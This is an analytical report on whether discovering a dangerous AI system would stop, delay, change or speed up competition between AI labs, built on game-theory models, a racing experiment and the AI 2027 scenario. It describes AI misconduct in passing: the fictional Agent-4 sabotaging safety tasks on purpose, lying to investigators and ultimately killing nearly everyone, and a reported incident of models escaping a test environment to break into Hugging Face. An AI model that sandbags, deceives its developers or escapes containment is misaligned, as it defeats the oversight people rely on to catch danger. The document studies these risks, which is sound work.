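# Would finding a dangerous AI system change the race between AI labs, or only delay it?

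## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, compete to be first with each improvement. They also test and monitor their models for signs of danger. When a lab finds such signs, some people expect it to pause and then continue as before, because its rivals are still competing. Others expect governments, courts and customers to react in ways that change the competition for every lab.

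*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a well-known fictional version of this disagreement. It follows an invented American lab, OpenBrain, into the autumn of 2027. By then OpenBrain depends on a model called Agent-4 for its research, and Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Signs of this appear in September. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety tasks, as one would expect if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, but the probes raise false alarms too, and nobody has conclusive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.

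A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is just two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and people keep control. The evidence and DeepCent's distance behind are the same in both endings, and the different outcomes result from two members changing sides.

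*AI 2027* is fiction, so neither vote in it is evidence of how a real committee would behave. It presents the race ending as the most plausible course, and the other ending as the likeliest route from the same point to an outcome with humans still in charge. It treats slowing down as the better choice but doesn't endorse everything that follows from that choice in the story.

In the race ending, a few quick fixes after the vote make the warning signs go away, and the lab takes their absence for safety. In the slowdown ending, researchers isolate older copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain has enough evidence to shut the model down only after this. The best evidence therefore comes from the slowdown, and a lab that keeps going may never get the proof that would have justified stopping.

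### What counts as detection

Detection means finding evidence that a particular AI system is dangerous. The evidence can be about what the system could do, what it has done, or what harm has followed.

A test can reveal a dangerous capability, which is something an AI system could do that would cause grave harm if someone misused it or the system acted on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human help) as examples. In a real case, the AI lab Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had identified serious vulnerabilities in widely used software (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). This ability was dangerous because of what an attacker could do with it.

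Dangerous conduct is harmful or unauthorised action that a system has taken by itself. Agent-4's sabotage is one example. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes another from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such conduct raises the question of whether the system will do such things unprompted, which a capability test leaves open. Rivals can also dismiss it by telling themselves that the fault lay in one lab's training or security and that their own model is different.

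Another kind of evidence is actual harm, such as deaths, injuries or damage. It is the hardest evidence to dismiss, but it comes latest. A near-catastrophe is an event that could have become a catastrophe but was stopped or happened to end with limited harm. It is easier to dispute, because people have to agree on what would otherwise have happened. A "warning shot" also depends on interpretation, because the term commonly means a limited incident that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come.

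Lawmakers have had to draw these lines too. California's law on advanced AI (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Most of the definition of such an incident requires harm, such as death or injury after a loss of control. Conduct without harm qualifies only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a test does not have to report it within 15 days.

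The OECD's experts instead make a single distinction, which *Name it to tame it* sets out: an "AI incident" has led to harm, while an "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to it. Capability findings and narrow escapes would both seem to count as AI hazards, although a capability finding is a forecast about a system and a narrow escape is an event that outsiders may have witnessed.

### Why labs race

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that its contributors share no single definition of "race", and cites an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone. In this report, a race between labs is a contest in which each lab gains by being ahead and therefore has a reason to move faster than it otherwise would. The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leading lab's present capability.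 It is two months in *AI 2027* and one month in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a later scenario in which OpenBrain has two close competitors.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two forces that push labs to go faster than they would if they decided together. One is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win. The other is that a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, so a lab that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds. Economists call that danger the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the critical period of development in 18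 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule that limits every lab at once.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps argues that, between states, speed is less dangerous than a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race could shorten that period. But her argument is about miscalculation between governments, and it gives a lab with a dangerous model little reason to hurry.

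A small example shows how the incentives fit together. The numbers are illustrative and estimate nothing. Two labs want a prize worth 100.

- If both pause until the technology is safe, they share the prize and each gets 50.
- If one races alone, it gets 90 and the other gets 10, unless there is a catastrophe. The chance of one is 10 percent.
- If both race, each gets 50, again unless there is a catastrophe. The chance is now 20 percent.
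- A catastrophe leaves both with 0.

A lab that races alone can therefore expect 0.9 × 90 = 81, and the lab that pauses can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 50 = 40.

| Expected payoff (Lab A, Lab B) | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 50, 50 | 9, 81 |
| Lab A races | 81, 9 | 40, 40 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 81 by racing and 50 by pausing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 40 by racing and 9 by pausing. Lab A therefore does better by racing in either case. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 40 each, although both would prefer to pause together and get 50 each.

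Both labs racing is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. A lab that paused alone would drop from 40 to 9, so one lab reconsidering would not be enough to end the race. The joint pause is not an equilibrium, because either lab could go from 50 to 81 by racing while the other stayed paused.

Whatever the rival does, racing adds 31 to a lab's own expected payoff and takes 41 from the rival's. The difference of 10 is the value destroyed by the added danger. A lab that races alone bears 9 of that 10 itself, since most of the prize would have been its own, but it races anyway because its share rises from 50 to 90. Fear of holding back while the rival races, and being left with a payoff of only 9, is enough to make a lab race even if it isn't reckless about the risk. *Superintelligence and the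 Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about governments, that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable.

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player has a temptation payoff for defecting alone (here 81), a reward for joint cooperation (50), a punishment for joint defection (40) and a "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (9). Only the order of the four matters. Finding a dangerous system can therefore raise everyone's estimate of the danger without changing that order, in which case both labs keep racing but expect worse outcomes.

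The label "prisoner's dilemma" has become common in descriptions of the real industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it in July, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for tools to slow development and acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone. This is decent evidence that people inside the labs see their position this way, but it doesn't establish that the payoffs are actually ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma.

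The example also simplifies a lot. It assumes that the labs choose once and at the same moment, that they agree about the risks, and that a joint pause always ends in safe technology. Nobody outside the two labs can act, and the payoffs ignore effects on anyone else. The most questionable number is perhaps the 0, which treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing a market. A chief executive who expected to die in the catastrophe would assign it a far lower number.

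### Stopped, delayed, changed or faster

At least four things can happen to a race after a detection.

The race can stop, and in some models it does, though this sounds naive given the table above. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises one such model with two firms. If monitoring is precise enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, even though each would prefer the other to stop first.

The race is merely delayed if it resumes after a pause with the same incentives and rules. A pause is a temporary stop or slowing of training, testing or release. A delay may still be useful. In Gan's model, safety research continues during a pause while capability research stops, so the lab knows more about how to control the next level of capability when it gets there.

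The race has changed if finding a dangerous system alters the labs' incentives or the rules they face, so that they choose differently even after the alarm has faded. They may still compete hard, but perhaps under a limit on how fast any lab may go, or under liability that makes racing alone less attractive.

Finally, the race can speed up. Ding analyses how a truthful safety warning can lead a rival to accelerate, because a lab that has found a dangerous capability has probably also made progress.

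Delay and change are easy to confuse because they look the same while the pause lasts. In both cases, labs halt training runs, executives express concern, and officials hold meetings. One can tell them apart by comparing the labs' position after the pause with their position just before the detection, including whether a lab still gains as much by being first, whether it faces a new penalty for causing harm, and whether a new rule binds both it and its rivals. If the payoffs in the example are still 81, 50, 40 and 9, both labs will race again, and the pause was a delay even if it lasted two years. An enforceable common rule that remains after the pause would be a change, even if the pause lasted only three weeks.

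New rules would not necessarily slow the race. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in the model, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up, although the audits could reduce risk by getting labs to put more effort into safety. By the test above, such an agreement may change how carefully labs race but not how fast.

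The result is also split in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the race ends among American labs but continues against China. OpenBrain retreats to a safer and weaker model, and the Chinese lab DeepCent starts to catch up. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By December the two countries have systems of similar capability, and their diplomats discuss a joint pause and an international inspection body but reach no agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* offers a general reason to expect this pattern: regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that is much harder beyond the borders of a single state. Finding a dangerous system can therefore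 change the race between labs under one government while doing little to change the race between governments.

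## The argument that a discovery leaves the race as it was

A lab can fully believe that its system is dangerous and still expect to do better by carrying on. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Being first is worth far more than being second.
2. A catastrophe would hit every lab, whoever caused it.
3. The rival will go on whatever this lab does.
4. The danger is about the same whether or not this lab takes part.

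If all four premises are true, news of danger lowers the value of both racing and waiting, and racing remains the better choice. People in popular debate tend to state only some of the premises. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that disputes the argument, quotes a proponent of racing: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." That line contains the first and third premises. People usually leave out the fourth, although the argument fails without it.

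In the two-lab example, the chance of catastrophe rose from 10 to 20 percent when a second lab joined the race. Suppose instead that the rival is racing and the chance of catastrophe is p whether or not this lab joins. The lab can then expect 50(1 − p) if it races and 10(1 − p) if it pauses.

| Chance of catastrophe | Racing pays | Pausing pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 32 |
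| 50% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Racing has five times the expected value of pausing at any probability of disaster below 100 percent. If a test raised both labs' estimates of that probability from 20 to 90 percent, what they were competing for would lose most of its expected value, but neither lab would have a reason to drop out.

Making the catastrophe worse doesn't make pausing the better choice either. If each lab loses 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of ending up with 0, then at a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 40 − 200 = −160 and pausing is worth 8 − 200 = −192. Racing is still better by 32, because the expected loss from catastrophe is 200 either way.

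The difference does shrink as p rises, though, and this matters if racing costs more than pausing. Suppose a lab that races has to spend 5 more on computing than a lab that pauses. Racing is then better only if 40(1 − p) is more than 5, which means the risk must be below 87.5 percent. So even if all four premises hold, bad enough news about the risk could lead a lab to pause.

### Tan's preemption model

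Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, turns this reasoning into a model of preemption, where a player may act early just to keep the other from acting first. The players are the governments of the United States and China, which are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Tan expects the main result to hold with more players, including private companies.

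The paper starts from the puzzle that both countries are speeding up their work on AGI, even though it is about as uncertain as an investment can be. In finance, it usually pays to wait when an investment is irreversible and its outcome very uncertain, since waiting can prevent an expensive mistake. Economists have found that even in some winner-takes-all patent races, all the competitors may hold back until the uncertainty clears.

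Tan's model has five quantities:

- V is the value of AGI, which changes randomly over time.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- S is the share of V that goes to the follower, the player who doesn't deploy first. Tan takes it to be close to 0.
- π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, so that no catastrophe follows. It rises with the time spent on safety research, at a diminishing rate.
- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player.

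The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player is indifferent between leading and following when the two are equal. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it cancels and leaves (1 − S)πV − I = SπV. Solving for V gives the preemption threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Above this threshold, each player would rather lead than follow. The formula for it doesn't include D, the harm from a catastrophe, so making D ten times larger doesn't change the threshold.

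Tan then asks when deployment is worth it in its own right, meaning that the leader's expected payoff is above zero. Here D does count. The survival threshold, as Tan calls it, is:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

In the "suicide region" between the two thresholds, AGI is valuable enough that each player would rather deploy it than let the other do so, but not valuable enough to justify the risk. An example with I = 10 and S = 0 illustrates how this works.

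| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Chance of alignment (π) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 20 | 120 |

If V = 30 in the first row, the leader can expect 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the follower can expect −20. Deploying therefore loses money on average, but less than following does.

When D rises to 1,000, the region widens because its upper edge moves from 37.5 to 262.5 while its lower edge doesn't change. (Tan's proof subtracts the edges in the wrong order, but the widening does follow from the formulas.) The players are no more eager to deploy than before. At V = 100 they would deploy in either case, but now they should expect to lose by doing so.

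Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a nuclear war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes compared with waiting. With AGI, waiting offers no such protection if the other side deploys. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* likewise argues that states share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize, so the risk becomes a "cost of doing business".

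The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability stays in the formula through π. Most detections change a lab's estimate of that probability. A lab that catches its model deceiving it learns that alignment is less likely than it thought, not that extinction would be worse. In the third row, a fall in π from 80 to 50 percent raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 20. Players who would have deployed at V = 15 now hold off, though at V = 30 they still deploy. The size of this effect depends on I. If a lab has already spent most of the money when it finds the danger, the remaining cost is small, and so is the effect.

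The model is also of little use for predicting how long a player would wait. V moves randomly over time, but the thresholds come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment, and Tan leaves the best time to deploy to future work. So the model gives a reason to deploy rather than come second, but it doesn't include what both players could learn about safety by waiting together.

### Warning shots and Tan's remedies

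Tan applies the result to warning shots. His examples are a trading agent that sets off a financial crash, a system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid, and people using openly available models to make a new pathogen. Such an event might convince both players that D is larger than they thought. But since D cancels, Tan predicts that the event would do little by itself to slow the race.

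It could even speed the race up. Suppose each player believes that its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. With S = 0, the advantage of leading over following becomes:

πV − I + D(π − the rival's π)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". D no longer cancels, so a larger D makes leading more attractive. If a player gives itself an 80 percent chance of alignment and its rival 75 percent, the preemption threshold is 6.25 when D is 100. A warning shot that doubled D to 200 would lower the threshold to 0, and the player would then deploy no matter how little the AGI was worth. Each player can believe it is more likely than its rival to align its AGI, although they can't both be right. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, as examples of this thinking.

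His one exception is that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make players and regulators change the payoffs. He considers two ways they could do so.

One is private liability, a penalty that falls on the leader alone. The leader would deposit money before deployment, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because the follower pays nothing, the penalty doesn't cancel out. In the first row of the table, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached 62.5. A liability of 200, twice D, raises the preemption threshold to the same 62.5, and a liability of 50 raises it to 25. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, so the exact rule is realistic only for smaller disasters. A leader who expected total dominance might also deploy anyway and forfeit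 the money.

The other is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that gives some of the winner's gains to the loser. Giving the follower 40 percent of the value would also raise the threshold to 62.5, and an equal split would remove the reason to preempt.

Tan is less sure about monitoring. A leader who learns that a rival is far behind can slow down, but a player who is behind and learns that a rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

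With this exception, Tan's conclusion is quite close to the opposing view. He holds that a warning shot "in isolation" changes little. Someone who expects governments to react could agree, but would disagree with Tan about how likely liability or prize-sharing is to follow.

### An experiment on racing under risk

Tan's players are perfectly rational. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people compete for money in a small simulated AI race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs.

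Each player represented a company with one competitor. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Winners, including those who tied, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of their choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group.

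| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60. They found no sign of this, and the difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction. People's appetite for risk, measured by an earlier choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

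The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe more often than the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.049 for each comparison). This is weak evidence that players responded to risk. About 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group, and the difference in choices is no longer significant once the regressions control for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

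Players seem to have responded more to each other. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe, depending on the regression. Doubling the odds turns a 50 percent chance into 67 percent. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio was only about 1.3 for a player who had just chosen Safe (p = 0.057).

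The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). The effect isn't significant in a regression that leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, meaning they planned them after the original predictions had failed.

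The experiment can't test Tan's cancellation, because the risk was private. Players reduced their own risk by choosing Safe, but a player who waits in Tan's model faces the same catastrophe anyway. The setback is closer to Tan's liability, and on that reading it's a little discouraging that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent had no visible effect. The design may be partly responsible, because even in the 90 percent group, a player in a nine-round game would win the whole prize at a risk of just 10 percent by choosing Unsafe once against a rival who never did.

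### Is the race winner-takes-all?

Tan assumes that the first country to get AGI will dominate its rival militarily and economically. Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that it isn't obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites two reasons to doubt such an advantage: countermeasures might protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and espionage might quickly erase a lead.

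Those doubts concern states. For labs, the prize is mostly commercial, and customers can switch to a better model that arrives later. Gan therefore treats winner-takes-all as an extreme case. In his calibration, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. Even this moderate advantage leads labs to put half of their computing power into capability research. If being early mattered half as much, they would put in 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent instead of 75. But Gan chose the strength of the advantage to produce the 50 percent figure, so his results show what a moderate advantage could do but don't measure how large the advantage really is.

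In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This resembles Tan's suicide region, but here firms choose how much to devote to safety.

President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this will race whether or not it is true.

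In the equal-risk case, the first premise is stronger than necessary. If second place were worth 40 instead of 10, racing would still be worth more, at 50(1 − p) against 40(1 − p). The value of second place matters once joining the race adds risk. If the rival alone creates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and second place is worth 10, this lab gains by joining as long as the total risk stays below 84 percent. If second place is worth 40, the limit falls to 36 percent.

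The second premise, that a catastrophe hits every lab, is true of human extinction but doubtful for anything much smaller. After a limited disaster, the lab responsible might lose customers and face lawsuits while its rivals gained. Tan acknowledges that giving both players the same D is a simplification. His argument that D cancels out therefore fits extinction better than a smaller disaster that might come first as a warning.

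### Is the rival's conduct fixed?

Tan's model has the third premise built in. Each player compares leading with following, and following means that the other player has deployed, so the comparison leaves out the case where both hold back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race between states is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it can't be confident that the other will hold back. Each side's conduct therefore depends partly on what it expects the other to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking a race. If that is right, an American lab or official who treats Chinese acceleration as inevitable could help cause it.

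*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more mixed result. In its model, two countries compete, and one or the other is certain to develop AGI. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. News of danger can therefore affect the race even if nobody can stop AGI from arriving.

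Gan's model suggests that one lab's restraint can lead its rivals to hold back too, though by less. When one of three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. But if the prize is small enough compared with what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up. In the experiment, players who copy an Unsafe choice may also copy a Safe one.

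### Does joining really add no risk?

The fourth premise looks the weakest. Each of the three labs in Gan's model counts only a third of the danger it adds. If each lab counted all of that danger, the share of computing power going into capability research would fall from 50 percent to about 3 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 33 percent. Labs in this model do add risk, and they race as hard as they do partly because they underweight it.

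In Gan's model, labs also race harder if safety research turns out to be a quarter less productive than expected, because waiting then adds less safety. They raise their research share from 50 percent to the maximum of 95, and the chance of catastrophe becomes 89 percent, compared with about 86 if they had stayed at 50. So a lab that discovered its safety methods didn't work well might have less reason to wait, even though the danger had grown.

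The equal-risk assumption is hardest to defend when a lab has found a danger in its own system. If the lab now thinks its system has a 70 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 75 percent chance, Tan's saviour premium becomes negative. The lab's preemption threshold is about 21 when D = 100 and about 86 when D = 1,000, so a worse catastrophe makes the lab more willing to let its rival go first.

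A lab that discovers its system is dangerous may still stay in the race. If its rivals use similar methods, their systems probably have the same flaw, and the lab may conclude that dropping out would only let an equally dangerous competitor win. The effect of a discovery on the race therefore depends largely on whether the flaw comes from one lab's mistake or from methods that all the labs use.

Even if the labs share a flaw, the risk is higher when both race than when one pauses, because two labs running dangerous systems give a catastrophe more chances to happen. In the original two-lab example, joining a racing rival raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent. If the lab loses D in a catastrophe, racing is worth 40 − 0.2D and pausing is worth 9 − 0.1D, so pausing is better once D is above 310, about six times the lab's half of the prize.

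## When known danger makes restraint the better choice

In the two-lab example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if one lab races and 20 percent if both do, so a lab that joins the race increases a danger it also faces. At those odds the prize is still worth the risk, but evidence of greater danger can make pausing the better choice even if no regulator intervenes.

Suppose tests convince both labs that the risk is 50 percent if one races and 70 percent if both race. A lab that races alone can now expect 0.5 × 90 = 45, which is less than the 50 it gets from a joint pause, so pausing is better if the rival pauses. But if the rival races, racing yields 0.3 × 50 = 15 and pausing yields only 0.5 × 10 = 5. There are now two equilibria, one where both labs race and one where both pause. If the risk when both race is instead 95 percent, racing when the rival races yields only 2.5, while pausing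 still yields 5. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does.

| Risk if one races / both race | Rival pauses: race or pause | Rival races: race or pause | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 81 or 50 | 40 or 9 | Both race |
| 50% / 70% | 45 or 50 | 15 or 5 | Both race, or both pause |
| 50% / 95% | 45 or 50 | 2.5 or 5 | Both pause |
| 20% / 90% | 72 or 50 | 5 or 8 | One races, the other pauses |

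The last row shows what game theorists call a game of chicken. One lab racing adds little danger, but a second adds a lot, so each lab wants to race only if the other doesn't.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent if one lab races and 70 percent if both do. Each lab then has a payoff of 50 if both pause and 15 if both race, so both prefer a joint pause. But if they are already racing when the evidence arrives, neither gains by stopping alone. A lab does better by pausing only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too. If the risk with both racing is 80 percent instead of 70, that threshold falls to one half, so the labs need less trust in each other when racing together is more dangerous.

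Under these payoffs, a catastrophe is still no worse than losing the whole prize. Let D again be each lab's loss in a catastrophe, and suppose each racing lab adds the same independent risk p of catastrophe, so the total risk when both race is 1 − (1 − p)². Pausing together is an equilibrium if p is at least 40/(90 + D). Racing together is an equilibrium if p is at most 40/(50 + D).

| Loss in a catastrophe (D) | Joint pause is stable from | Joint race is stable up to |
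|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 44% | p = 80% |
| 50 | p = 29% | p = 40% |
| 310 | p = 10% | p = 11% |
| 910 | p = 4.0% | p = 4.2% |

A larger D matters a great deal here, although it changed nothing when joining the race added no risk. If D is large, meaning the labs regard a catastrophe as far worse than losing, a risk of a few percent is enough to stop them, and there is hardly any range in which both outcomes are stable.

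### A race against a moving safety threshold

The example assumes that a pause is safe from the moment it starts, and that the labs choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop both assumptions. They model two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing). The model has four parts:

- Each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. The more advanced firm sets the frontier.
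- A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed g, which is slower than a racing firm. Neither firm can change g.
- There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that may start with a jump and can rise with the distance. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up.
- A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

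Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under "racing", both firms always go at full speed. Under "pacing", a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may go a little further but then waits. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, they both advance at the same speed as safety.

Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α. In one of the paper's illustrations, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

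| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

A racing firm gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than a firm that keeps to the threshold. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race. Below it, the firms prefer the race because the extra growth outweighs the profits they would lose to the danger. They count only their own lost profits, so their preference doesn't show whether the race is good for anyone else. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

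Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. Pacing is then worth 0.400 to each firm per unit of current profit, and racing is worth 0.345. But a firm with a small lead can't get the 0.400 just by slowing down. If its rival never slows, and the leader waits at the threshold until the rival catches up and then races again, the leader gets 0.340. That small shortfall from 0.345 is enough to keep both firms racing.

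Above the upper cutoff, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to wait at the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows. When two firms are level and one races, the other can't lower the frontier by stopping. But stopping makes the rival the leader, and the rival then has its own reason to avoid a disaster.

The firms no longer face a prisoner's dilemma here. Whenever both would be better off pacing, pacing is an equilibrium, because each firm can see what the other does and respond at once. In the middle region, they can sustain it with a simple strategy: both pace until one races, then both race forever.

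Evidence that the hazard is higher than the firms thought favours pacing, and so does faster safety research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing, which was the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.3, is then no longer an equilibrium, even though the hazard hasn't changed.

Evidence that safety is further behind than the firms thought can instead lead them to race. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, g back at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, two level firms will wait if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, a ninth of the average time to a disaster. If it would take longer, they race, because they would give up growth by waiting and still be in danger. So a lab may wait if it learns that a system is more dangerous than it thought, but race if it learns that making the system safe will take years.

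Gan separates two kinds of danger that affect what a pause can achieve. One comes from using a model of a given capability, and it continues every month the model is in use. The other comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it stops when training stops. In Gan's baseline, each accounts for half of the total hazard at full speed. If all the danger came from models in use and nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime, going slower would only add months of exposure.

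### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Labs often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to affect profits and danger only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it doesn't recover the lost ground.

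Pacing is never an equilibrium when the hazard is low and always one when it is high, whatever the lag. In between, it is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough, and the limit depends on the hazard. With the same numbers as before, a constant hazard of 0.6 allows a lag of about 0.09 units of time, and a hazard of 0.9 allows about 0.61. Beyond the limit, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would be better off pacing but each would gain by secretly breaking away.

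In this version, racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high. So openness makes restraint possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside AI evaluator such as METR track it from inside the company.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops can't start again. If the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. When neither can see clearly what the other is doing, they face a different problem, a war of attrition in which each keeps going and waits for the other to quit.

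### Why the cancellation result doesn't carry over

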